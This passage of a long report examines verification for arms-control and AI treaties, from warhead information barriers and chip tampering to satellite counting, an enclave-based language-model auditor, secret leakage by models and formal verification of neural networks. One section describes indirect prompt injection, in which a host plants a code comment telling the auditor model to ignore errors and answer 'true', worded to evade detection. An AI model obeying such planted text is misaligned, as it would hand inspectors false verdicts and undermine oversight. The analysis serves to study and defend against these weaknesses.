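Here *Mᵢ* is the measured count in bin *i*, *Tᵢ* is the template's count, and the sum runs over the twelve bins. Radioactive decay is random, so a bin that should contain *T* counts will typically be off by about the square root of *T*. Dividing by *T* allows for this, so each bin adds roughly 1 to the total when the item matches.

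An invented example with three bins and 20,000 counts shows the effect:

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 10,000 | 6,400 | 3,600 | |
| Matching item | 10,100 | 6,320 | 3,580 | 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1 |
| Different item | 9,600 | 7,200 | 3,200 | 16 + 100 + 44.4 = 160.4 |

The different item has an extra source of radiation in the middle bin. Because the total is fixed, the other two bins have fewer counts, which also raises the score.

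The whole program is about 4,000 bytes, which is short enough for a patient person to read in full, and it needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory.

Kütt and Glaser tested the device with small laboratory sources. The valid item was cobalt-60, and the invalid item was the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source placed further from the detector. They measured each item 150 times. With an arbitrary threshold of 100, every valid measurement passed and every invalid one failed, and the two groups of scores were far apart.

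The experiment is a good test of whether the device gives repeatable readings and detects a small addition, but it doesn't test whether the device would accept a second genuine warhead, which might be older than the first or slightly different in manufacture. The template was the average of the same 150 valid measurements, with the same sources in the same place. If one bin of the template holds 40,000 counts and a second warhead differs by 2 percent in that bin, the difference of 800 counts adds 16 to the score from that bin alone. Kütt and Glaser leave the threshold to negotiators, who would have to know how much real warheads of one type vary. Only the host knows that, and a host that planned to cheat would want to exaggerate the variation.

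In 2020, Glaser and colleagues used data from a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball. They set the threshold at 30, which random scatter alone should exceed about once in 1,000 measurements of a valid item. All 100 measurements of the ball passed. The ball is much closer to a weapon than the cobalt was, but the template again came from the same object that was being tested.

They also proposed storing the template on a punched card, which a simple electromechanical reader can handle. The card has 512 hole positions: 288 for the twelve bins, 208 for arbitrary padding that stops the inspector from guessing the contents, and 16 for detecting reading errors. The device displays the card's hash when the parties first validate it against a trusted warhead, and the inspector checks at each later visit that the hash is the same.

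A card also lets the host reveal part of the template by laying a mask with cut-out windows over the card. Each count is a binary number of 24 digits. If the windows show that the first eleven are zero, the inspector knows the count is below 8,192 and learns nothing else about it. The host could also reveal the full count in the bin that contains the thorium peak, so the inspector can check that nobody has hidden a radiation source nearby to upset the calibration.

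Even this device can leak information. It stops after a fixed number of counts, so it finishes sooner when the item is more radioactive. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) gives counting time as an example of how a detector can reveal a secret. Glaser and colleagues' easy remedy is to make the device wait until an agreed time before showing the result.

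### Changes that inspection can miss

The argument from the chip's age has a weakness. A company still makes the 6502, so a host could have a rigged copy made and print an old date on it. Kütt and Glaser acknowledge this and suggest finding a way to confirm the chip's age, or using an X-ray microscope to compare the chip with the known circuit.

For other equipment, Tolk similarly recommends buying parts anonymously, so that no adversary knows which ones to tamper with, and comparing them by eye, X-ray or microscope with a "golden copy" from a trusted supplier.

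Such a comparison would miss some changes. In 2013 Georg Becker, Francesco Regazzoni, Christof Paar and Wayne Burleson showed how to sabotage a chip by altering only its dopants, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. The wires and transistors keep their shapes, so the chip looks normal under an optical microscope. They used the method to weaken the design of a random number generator like Intel's, and the generator still passed its self-test. A year later another group reported that electron microscopes can reveal such changes, but only after someone strips off the layers above. X-ray images mainly show the metal wiring, so Kütt and Glaser's proposed check might also miss a dopant change.

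A small chip is still easier to defend. Inspectors could use the best method to examine 4,237 transistors one by one, which is not feasible for a chip with billions. But the best methods destroy the chip, so the inspector has to trust a different copy.

### Choosing copies at random

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that includes destroying one copy of the device and using another, but for a different reason. Each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private, and only one can be. New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, favoured the host. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead, and the host could partly dismantle it in their presence and stored it between visits.

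MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design the device together and that the inspector choose at random which of the host's certified copies to use and which to dismantle. They do not calculate how well this works. Suppose the host has rigged *r* of 20 copies, the inspector uses one copy and dismantles another, and dismantling a rigged copy always exposes it. The inspector catches the host with probability *r*/20. The cheating succeeds if the inspector uses a rigged copy and dismantles a clean one, which has probability *r*(20 − *r*)/380.

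| Rigged copies out of 20 | Host caught | Cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 26% |
| 15 | 75% | 20% |
| 20 | 100% | 0% |

A host that rigs every copy is certain to be caught, but one that rigs a single copy is as likely to succeed as to be caught, and most of the time the rigged copy stays in storage. Rigging one copy therefore benefits the host on average whenever success would help it more than exposure would hurt it.

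If the inspector dismantles *k* of the 20 copies, a single rigged copy still has a 1 in 20 chance of being the one in use, but the chance of catching it rises to *k*/20. Cheating is then worthwhile for the host only if the benefit of success is more than *k* times the harm from exposure. Dismantling 19 copies gives the inspector a 95 percent chance of catching the host but leaves no spares.

These figures hold only if dismantling a device reveals the change. If the laboratory would notice it only half the time, the chance of catching the host halves, and a dopant change that nobody looks for is never caught. Random choice also doesn't protect against a flaw in the common design, so MacArthur and colleagues want both sides to draw up that design together. They admit that the practicalities are poorly understood, and the inspector would have to guard the chosen copies inside the host's facility.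 Tolk adds that the inspector must choose before a device measures anything secret, because the host will not let the device leave afterwards.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a device that keeps TRIS's separation between a red side for secret data and a black side for the user. The host supplies the red hardware, and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Each party has its own black side, so neither has to read the result from the other's display.

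The host can then be fairly sure that its own hardware contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspector knows what the program is supposed to do. But a rigged processor in the host's hardware could ignore the program and report a pass, so the inspector still needs some way to examine the chips.

### Keeping the secret out of the electronics

Physicists at Princeton and MIT have tried to avoid this problem by never letting electronics record the secret. The sealed films in Philippe and colleagues' example, which are preloaded with a negative of the warhead, come from the Princeton approach. When the Princeton group carried out this approach, it used a grid of non-electronic neutron detectors instead of film.

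Suppose 3,000 neutrons would reach one detector through a genuine warhead. The host secretly loads that detector with 7,000 counts beforehand, so that it reads about 10,000 after the exposure. At another point, where 5,000 neutrons get through, the host loads 5,000. The inspector finds 10,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the weapon. If material is missing and 3,600 neutrons reach the first detector, it reads 10,600, well outside the normal scatter of about 100.

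The scatter in the readings must not reveal information either, so Philippe and colleagues require that the readings from any two genuine items be statistically indistinguishable, not only equal on average.

With two items, an inspector who assigns the detectors at random has a one in two chance of finding a mismatch. Repeating the test *n* times raises the chance to 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, or about 99.9 percent after ten rounds. Each round requires another exposure of a nuclear weapon, so Philippe and colleagues prefer to test a large group of items together.

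In 2016, R. Scott Kemp and colleagues at MIT proposed a method they call a physical cryptographic hash. Radiation passes through the weapon and then strikes a foil whose composition only the host knows. The detectors record only radiation from the foil, so the inspector sees the combined effect of the weapon and the foil and cannot work out the weapon's share. The inspector compares the result with that of a reference warhead measured with the same foil. The result depends on both the weapon's shape and its isotopes. Dizikes (2019), in *New High-Tech Method for Dismantling a Nuclear Warhead*, reports a successful test by an MIT team.

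Both sides can examine the instruments freely in these methods because the instruments never contain secret information. But the methods move some of the risk to the host. An information barrier shows only one bit even when something goes wrong. In the Princeton method, a misaligned warhead leaves a partial image on the detectors, which the inspector would see. Philippe and colleagues suggest adding a step where the host commits to the results before anyone looks at them, to protect the host from its own mistakes.

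The physics also does not solve the reference problem. The inspector still needs one warhead that is certainly real to compare the others against. Without it, a host that presents 26 identical dummies will pass because they all match.

### Is simplicity enough?

Kütt and Glaser judged in 2019 that thirty years of research had not produced a viable system, meaning one that a host would be willing to use on a secret object and that would also give an inspector high confidence in the answer. Glaser and colleagues repeated in 2020 that nobody had successfully authenticated an information barrier. The closest case they cite is an American barrier that the United States certified for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors could not authenticate it.

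Kütt and Glaser blame the complexity of the electronics. The table partly supports them, since four of the seven devices ran a full operating system (DOS, Windows or Linux). But CIVET didn't have one, and it still never became part of a treaty, even though Russian experts had studied its design and mostly approved of it. No treaty in those thirty years required anyone to confirm that a warhead was real, so governments had little reason to accept the risks of any device, simple or not. The record therefore doesn't show whether governments would have accepted a simpler device, and no suspicious government has yet had to decide whether to accept IBX II.

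Researchers also disagree on the more basic question of how much to measure. IBX II can be so simple because it only compares twelve numbers with twelve others, and any object with the right gamma spectrum will pass. Glaser and colleagues accept that a determined host might be able to fake that spectrum, and see such a test as a first layer, to be followed by more thorough measurements of some items. Kane and colleagues wanted much more from the start, with precise gamma spectra taken at several points along the weapon and measurements of its neutrons' energies. Those energies could reveal the chemical explosive around the core and expose a fake that used californium to imitate plutonium's neutrons. In their view, the best assurance comes from using every available signature. Each new signature would make the warhead harder to fake, but it would need its own detector, electronics and software,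 which both sides would have to examine.

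## Verification questions that simple devices cannot answer

IBX II only has to check whether a gamma spectrum matches a template. No device that simple can determine whether a data centre was used last month to design a weapon. People who want AI models to act as verifiers usually have questions like that in mind, and their case is strongest for such questions.

The other way to answer such questions is to send experts, who are scarce. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that inspectors at the IAEA and at the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Human inspectors also remember what they read, whereas the parties can erase an AI model's working memory after each inspection and limit what it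 reports. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could direct AI agents, even the company's own, to search a company's data for possible violations. Using the company's agents would mean relying on a verifier supplied by the host.

### Measuring, counting and judging meaning

Treaty questions differ in what they demand of a verifier, and also in how easily a person can check the answer.

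| Task | Example | Evidence | How a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a measurement with a template or limit | Is this missile the banned type? | A neutron reading | Repeat the measurement |
| Counting objects | How many bombers are at this base? | Satellite images | Look at the same images |
| Judging meaning | Did this computation serve a banned purpose? | Code, logs, training data | Read material the host wants to keep secret |

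Inspections under the INF Treaty are an example of the first task. Besides the X-ray scanner, inspectors had equipment that could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by their neutron emissions, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

Some questions about AI are just as simple. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on monitoring data centres, separates quantitative questions from semantic ones. Quantitative questions include how many operations a training run used and whether the model now running is on an approved list, which a program can check by comparing hashes. Semantic questions include what people use a model for, what kind of data its developers trained it on, and whether it reasons in text that people can read. Keyword filters often fail on semantic questions, especially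 when someone is trying to evade them.

Many proposed rules for AI are semantic, meaning that they depend on what a computation does. *If you can't trust then verify* gives the general form, in which two states agree that their computers may do A and B but not C and D. Sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, so a chemical inspector can check whether it is present. But the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the inspector must then determine whether a capability is dangerous. A power meter would give much the same reading for a model that searches for medicines and one that searches for poisons.

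### Counting bombers from orbit

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes using AI mainly for counting. Morić and Korda sought a successor to New START, which was due to expire in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation and opposed intrusive inspections, so their plan relies on satellites instead of visits.

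Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would monitor the air bases. An AI algorithm would detect the aircraft, classify them by type and count the nuclear bombers. When the weather allowed, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read the identification codes painted on the aircraft. Remote inspectors would then check that each bomber was where its owner had declared it to be. Morić and Korda illustrate the classification with radar images of the Russian air base at Dyagilevo from 2020.

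Warhead storage sites need a different technique. A radar satellite records the phase of each echo, which depends on the exact distance to the ground. If the phases from two passes over a road don't match, something disturbed the surface in between. Software could look for such changes and alert the inspectors. The host could help by covering roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, which passing trucks would disturb.

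The plan depends on the host's help throughout, and much of that help makes the AI's task easier. American B-52s that can carry nuclear weapons have fins about 30 centimetres long that the others lack. In the best ordinary commercial images, such a fin is one pixel long. With a large code painted on the aircraft, the AI only has to read the code, which is much easier than recognising the fin. The host would also open silo doors for passing satellites and could paint missile covers in distinctive colours.

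An opaque model causes fewer problems here than in judging meaning. Both sides can get the images, many of them from commercial companies, and anyone who doubts a count of twelve bombers can count them again. Missed objects are more worrying, because people might not look closely at an image in which the algorithm found nothing. The inspector can have people check a random sample of those images without asking the host for anything.

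The host would uncover the top of a missile so that satellites could count its re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads through the atmosphere. The main gap is that satellite images cannot show whether a cone holds a warhead or is a decoy. Morić and Korda accept this and treat the count as an upper limit. More capable AI would not close this gap because the images lack the information, but a fairly simple radiation detector beside the missile might.

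### An AI auditor with four possible answers

Answering questions of meaning usually requires evidence that the host will not show. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, April 2026) describes and tests a way to have a language model read that evidence and report almost nothing back.

The system has three AI agents. The inspector's agent turns a broad question into many narrow ones, and the host's agent hands over files on request. The third agent, the auditor, acts as the verifier between them. It reads the files and answers the questions.

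The auditor runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens inside it. The chip signs a statement identifying the program the enclave has loaded, and both sides can compare this with the published program.

Before the audit starts, the host's agent computes a hash of every file and gives the auditor the full list, so the host can't replace a file halfway through. The inspector's agent then asks a question, for example whether the code contains a certain algorithm. The auditor can list, search and read files, up to a limit such as 50 requests per question. A fixed filter restricts its answer to true, false, unsure or error. The inspector's agent gets no explanation. It uses the answer to choose its next question, and after enough answers it writes a verdict.

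The auditor and the host's agent both keep a running hash of their exchange:

*Hᵢ* = hash(*Hᵢ*₋₁, *qᵢ*, *aᵢ*)

Here *qᵢ* is the auditor's request, *aᵢ* is the host's reply, and *Hᵢ*₋₁ is the previous hash. Changing any message would change every hash after it. Both agents sign the result, so the host cannot later deny what it showed. The auditor also writes a full log of its reasoning, encrypted so that only the host can open it.

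With four possible answers, each question can reveal at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. Rowstron points out that this is far too little to copy a model's weights or a 256-bit key. But the limit applies to each session, so an inspector who learned two bits of the key with each question would need only four sessions to get it all. Some secrets are also much shorter than a key. In Simmons's account of the Minuteman silos, ten hidden bits were enough to identify a full silo. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* warns that even a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter when the inspector's device works on the host's secrets.

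### What the audits found

Rowstron tested the system on 21 codebases that researchers had published with their computer science papers, treating the code as secret. The inspector's agent had five properties to check:

- whether the code implements what the paper describes
- whether there is good evidence that the code produced the paper's results
- whether the code seems complete and tested
- whether it is of production or prototype quality
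- whether its cryptographic functions are correct

Each of the 21 audits lasted 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 narrow questions. A limit of 40 questions per audit would have cut seven of them short.

The expected answer for the first two properties was yes, and the system gave it in 37 of 42 cases. Rowstron read the five exceptions and thought the system was right. One repository, for instance, lacked the changes to the Linux operating system that its paper described. As a negative control, Rowstron then gave the inspector's agent a wrong paper, picked at random from the other 20. All 42 answers were no.

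This control is easy to pass, because a paper on video streaming has little in common with the code of a database. A state that wanted to cheat would show code that matched its declaration almost everywhere. Rowstron reports one harder case, from an audit of the project's own code, in which the system detected that a limit on the number of questions described in the draft paper had not yet been programmed.

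The other three properties concern only the code, which was the same in both runs, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed, or 29 percent. Rowstron puts the share at less than 20 percent, which is correct only if the total includes the 42 answers about the papers. Rowstron considers the questions about the code more subjective and the changed answers close to the borderline. That is a fair defence for production quality, where four of 21 answers changed, but less convincing for the cryptography, where eight changed. A government accused of a violation would ask for a second run if it knew the answer might be different.

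Rowstron also gave Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, full access to the codebases and had it compare its own answers with the system's. The two differed on 11 of the 105 answers, all on the last three properties. In three of the 11, the one-word answers matched and only the reasons differed. In the worst case, the system had judged a repository called StreamBox complete and tested, but Gemini CLI found that the source files were empty skeletons.

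The comparison probably understates the errors. Both systems used the same Google model, so they could easily make the same mistakes, and Gemini CLI had access to the first system's verdicts. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand. None of the codebases came from someone trying to deceive the auditor, which is the case that matters most for a treaty.

### A small model inside or a stronger one outside

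Rowstron offers two ways to run the auditor's language model. A small model with public weights, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama, can run entirely inside the enclave, so the host's files never leave it. Alternatively, the auditor can send what it reads to a much stronger model on an AI company's servers. Rowstron calls the second option a significant compromise but uses it for now because the results are better.

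All the results above come from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the stronger model, running outside the enclave. Rowstron gives no results for a small model inside it, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by protecting the host's secrets. The enclave was emulated because the test computer's processor lacked the necessary feature.

In effect, the parties must choose between a verifier they can enclose and one that does the job well. A company that already trusts Google with its code may accept sending the files out, which is why Rowstron lets the host supply its own account with the AI provider. Rival governments would both have trouble with this arrangement. The host would be sending secrets to a third party, and the inspector would be depending on a model that runs on the host's account, perhaps with a provider the host controls.

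Newer chips with their own enclaves may let a large model run inside one. That would remove much of the host's problem, although Rowstron notes that attackers have extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring timing and power use. The large model would still be opaque to the inspector, as the 8-billion-parameter Llama is, and the chip's signed statement only identifies the program.

### An AI inspector for power and temperature readings

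Hausenloy and Li built a language-model inspector for a narrower task. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, they gave Anthropic's Claude, with some supporting software, recordings of computer chips' power use, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature. In their demonstration, Claude classified each recording by whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one, and by the model's size. It returned each verdict with a confidence level and the supporting signals.

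That account gives no accuracy figures. The demonstration makes it plausible that a general-purpose model can do this work, but treaty parties would need to know how often the model is wrong, both in general and when a host deliberately alters its power use to disguise training.

Neither question in the demonstration was about meaning, so a small statistical program that both sides could examine might sort the same recordings. The reason to use a language model here would be that it can notice an odd pattern nobody thought to program for. The model's list of supporting signals helps a human reviewer, but the host would have to accept a much less restricted output than Rowstron's four words.

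### Instructions planted in the evidence

A host can fool a radiation detector with a dummy that emits the right gamma rays, but it cannot give the detector instructions. A language model receives its task and its evidence as text in the same stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. A host could therefore hide a comment in its code telling the model to ignore errors and answer "true", an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

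Rowstron concedes that keeping planted instructions away from the auditor is not feasible without making the audit worse, because the auditor has to read the files to judge them. A host may therefore manipulate the auditor and receive a clean result. The defence is that the attack leaves proof, because the planted text must be in the files before the audit begins and becomes part of the signed exchange once the auditor reads it. Rowstron used two formal verification tools on the protocol, and one confirmed that an injection always ends up in the signed chain. It did not test whether the language model would obey the injection.

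An encrypted log may be a good deterrent between companies, because a court can order the host to open it, but no court has that power over a nuclear-armed state. An inspector who suspects a planted instruction holds a hash of the exchange but can't read it, and the host can refuse to provide the key, so the log does little to deter a covert adversary.

Rowstron also suggests having the inspector ask the model whether the files contain any sign of prompt injection. This could catch a clumsy attempt. But the host is trying to manipulate that same model, and a careful host would write the injected instructions with that question in mind.

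The output filter protects the host by stopping the auditor from revealing secrets. It does not protect the inspector here, because it allows the answer "true" whether the auditor reached it honestly or gave it on the host's orders.

### What a capable analyst can infer

The host worries that a better analyst learns more from the same evidence. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) made this argument about small satellites and AI. States need information about each other to trust an agreement, but some of that information has other uses, so technology that improves monitoring does not always make agreements easier.

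Daley, writing in August 2026, applies the argument to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a certain size, and the chips would produce signed reports of how much computing they did. Even if the reports contained only totals, a capable analyst could use a series of them to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, and could learn from gaps and outages how reliable the country's computers are. Combined with satellite images, hiring and publications, the totals might reveal when the next model is due. The host must also consider what future AI systems could infer from data that the inspector has kept.

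Daley describes a feedback loop that follows from this. The host fears such inferences and restricts what it provides, which leaves the inspector less certain about compliance. Better AI analysis restores some of that certainty but makes the host more fearful. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite the remaining doubt and demand more access, which makes the host still more reluctant. A technically better monitor can therefore make an agreement less likely.

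Daley proposes a remedy he calls "filterability". It should be technically possible to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the inspector collected, kept and disclosed. He calls it conjecture whether anyone can do this for large AI data centres against a hostile state.

The loop is an argument about incentives, and Daley supports it with Cold War history instead of data about AI. The argument's strength also depends on where the analysis happens. Daley's signed reports leave the country, so the inspector can analyse them with any system for as long as it likes. Rowstron's auditor may infer a great deal from the host's files, but it retains nothing after the session ends and passes on at most 80 bits. The danger then lies mainly in the questions, because an inspector with 40 of them could ask about a military project unrelated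 to the treaty.

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* addresses that danger. The two parties sign a plan that sets out what the monitor may ask, and a language model with public weights carries it out inside an enclave. The model never evaluates questions outside the plan, and both parties must sign any change. Rowstron mentions a similar extension in which the host approves each question first. In a treaty, the host would probably object to the questions most likely to expose it, so the negotiators would need to agree on most of them beforehand.

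Short answers also matter because language models can leak secrets when they write freely. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested this by giving each model a secret word and asking it to write a short story without revealing the word. The word never appeared, but the stories often gave it away. One model told to hide "patience" wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, while leakage reached 83 to 84 percent in models with 12 billion or more. Unlike Simmons's subliminal channel, which someone had to design, these leaks were unintended, and the more capable models leaked more. A host would therefore have good reason to refuse a verifier that explains its answers in prose.

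### Could a treaty ask only simple questions?

Negotiators have often replaced a hard question with an easier one. New START counted every heavy bomber as carrying one nuclear warhead, whatever its load. This figure was nearly always wrong, because American and Russian bombers carry none in peacetime and could carry several in a war, but it meant inspectors only had to count aircraft. Morić and Korda suggest similar fixed numbers for missiles.

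AI agreements could do the same, for example by limiting the number of operations in a training run or listing approved models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some, while others would need large investments in new monitoring equipment.

Simple rules also make cheating easier to punish. People often argue that random checks are enough against a covert adversary, because catching it once is enough. One reader of the forum post *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* doubted that this works when an AI inspector looks for forbidden uses rather than enforcing a hard limit or a list of permitted models. The doubt seems justified, because running a model that is not on the list is a violation, and one example proves it. An AI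 inspector will sometimes raise alarms about innocent work, so a single alarm proves little, and a cheater can dismiss a true one as another mistake. Anthropic is similarly cautious with Clio, its system for analysing how customers use Claude. Clio helps the company find coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately keeps its results from triggering automatic enforcement.

A simple rule leaves a wider specification gap. Large training runs need chips and power that are hard to hide, so Daley defends limits on training as a reasonable start, but not as a permanent measure. Better algorithms can produce a more dangerous model with the same number of operations. Some models also gain abilities when they use more computation on each answer, without any new training. A state could also divide one large run among several companies or countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the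 1997 procedures for chemical weapons still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Negotiators would have to keep revising the limit.

A list of approved models is less affected by new algorithms, because a new model is not approved until someone adds it. But deciding which models to list also requires judging how dangerous they are. Experts from both sides could spend months on that judgement in an agreed setting, instead of leaving it to a machine during each inspection. They would still need some way to examine a model that its owner wants to keep secret.

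Neither rule covers how a model is used. A model on the approved list, running on declared chips and trained within the limit, could help one laboratory design a vaccine and another design a pathogen. Biological weapons have long posed the same problem. Daley cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who point out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the factory around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. A treaty could ban fermenters above a certain size, but that would also restrict breweries. If governments want to forbid a purpose while allowing the equipment, someone or something has to interpret the evidence.

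## Small, interpretable and formally verified models as verifiers

IBX II compares twelve numbers with twelve others, and Rowstron's auditor reads whole codebases. Some models fall between the two in complexity. They learn from examples but are simple enough that both sides can inspect them, or that a program can prove some of their properties.

### Models a person can read whole

The simplest interpretable models are rule lists (if-then statements applied in order), decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions) and scoring systems (which add up points and compare the total with a threshold). An invented scoring system for a data centre's power readings gives 2 points if average power stays above 80 percent of the maximum for a day, 2 if power dips briefly at regular intervals and 1 if power rises and falls together across all the racks. It subtracts 3 points if power drops at night.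 A total of 3 or more means "probably training a model".

A rule that uses four yes-or-no features has only 16 possible inputs, so both sides can check them all, and the rule cannot contain a hidden switch. But the host can also work out from the rule that a training run scoring 5 would score only 2 if it slowed down at night.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of interpretable models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that people should use them from the start instead of trying to explain opaque models afterwards. An explanation added later only approximates what the model does and may misdescribe it. This problem is worse in arms control, where the host might supply both the model and the explanation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and questions whether high-stakes decisions ever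 require an opaque model.

That doubt depends on simple models being accurate enough. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that they usually are when the data form a table and the outcomes are partly random. Many models then fit about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin's team had to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and cable records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The power company's engineers could also read the simple model and point out mistakes in the data.

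Rudin accepts that this fails for images and language. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so chance plays little part in the answer, and very large neural networks dominate such problems.

Recent comparisons on tabular data are less favourable to simple models than Rudin's account suggests. *TabArena* (2025) ranks models with the Elo system from chess and gives 1,569 points to the best neural network and 919 to the best linear model. On the usual Elo scale, the linear model would beat the neural network on about 2 percent of datasets. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that an opaque model pretrained for tabular data now leads the same benchmark.

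Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins, but not the size of each win. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on a 0-to-1 scale for seven datasets. The opaque method XGBoost beat the better of logistic regression and a single decision tree by 0.015 to 0.042 on five of them, and by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. Rudin would reply that linear models are too simple to be a fair test and that modern methods build much better trees than older ones did. Even so, treaty parties would have to measure the gap for their own task. They also could not pick the best interpretable method in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification.

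Some newer methods almost close the accuracy gap by combining a readable rule with an opaque model. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, fit a new linear rule for every case, and its coefficients fully determine the prediction. Across 386 evaluations, their method was only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than a leading opaque model. But an opaque model selects the past examples the rule should fit and supplies the target values. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a method that shows how much each past example counted, with almost no loss of accuracy (82.87 percent against 82.91), but it also uses an opaque model to determine which examples are similar. Either method may satisfy a company, but an inspector would have to keep the opaque model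 in the trusted computing base, because whoever trained it could influence the rule.

### Proving a statement about every input

Researchers may be able to prove facts about a neural network's behavior even if nobody can interpret how it works. Formal verification aims to prove that the network's output meets a given condition for every input in a given region. Testing can't prove this when the region contains too many inputs to try, so a program calculates limits on each layer's output.

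Suppose a tiny network takes two readings from a data centre, *x*₁ for average power and *x*₂ for how much the power fluctuates. It computes

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₂ − *h*₁ − 0.5

and reports "training" if *y* is above zero. The readings are 3 and 2, and the inspector wants to know whether the host could change the verdict by shifting each reading by up to 1. The property to prove is that *y* is above zero whenever *x*₁ is between 2 and 4 and *x*₂ is between 1 and 3.

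In the first layer, *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 2 − 3 = −1 and at most 4 − 1 = 3. Replacing negative values with zero puts *h*₁ between 0 and 3. In the same way, *h*₂ is between 3 and 7. The lowest possible *y* therefore seems to be 3 − 3 − 0.5 = −0.5, which doesn't prove the property. It doesn't disprove it either, because *h*₁ reaches 3 only when *x*₁ is 4, and *h*₂ falls to 3 only when *x*₁ is 2. The program can get tighter limits by splitting the region in two:

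| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 3 to 7 | −0.5 to 6.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 6 | 0.5 to 5.5 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 4 to 7 | 0.5 to 6.5 |

In both halves *y* stays above zero, so no shift of that size can hide the training run. The best programs carry formulas through the network instead of plain ranges, which lets terms such as *x*₁ cancel out. They still must split hard cases, and each neuron that might or might not be zero can double the number of pieces, so a large network can take far too long to check.

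### What the tools could prove in 2026

Researchers compare these programs every year. (They usually call them verifiers, but here they are called proof tools to distinguish them from treaty instruments.) *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 teams entered 13 tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part the year before.

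The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. That figure flatters the field somewhat, because a set of problems enters the main track only if at least half the entrants vote for it. These are the winner's results on seven of the 24 sets:

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
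| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Detecting malware | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying small photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

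A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every property of VGG-16, the largest network, but some of those properties allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers are far smaller, but the people who proposed their problems had removed the easy ones. Large language models are also transformers, but the ones tested here had only two or three layers and classified about 60 percent of photographs correctly.

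Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. The competition report gives results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel, classified 83.5 percent of unaltered images correctly, and the tool could prove the correct answer safe for 66.0 percent of the images. For another, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, those figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

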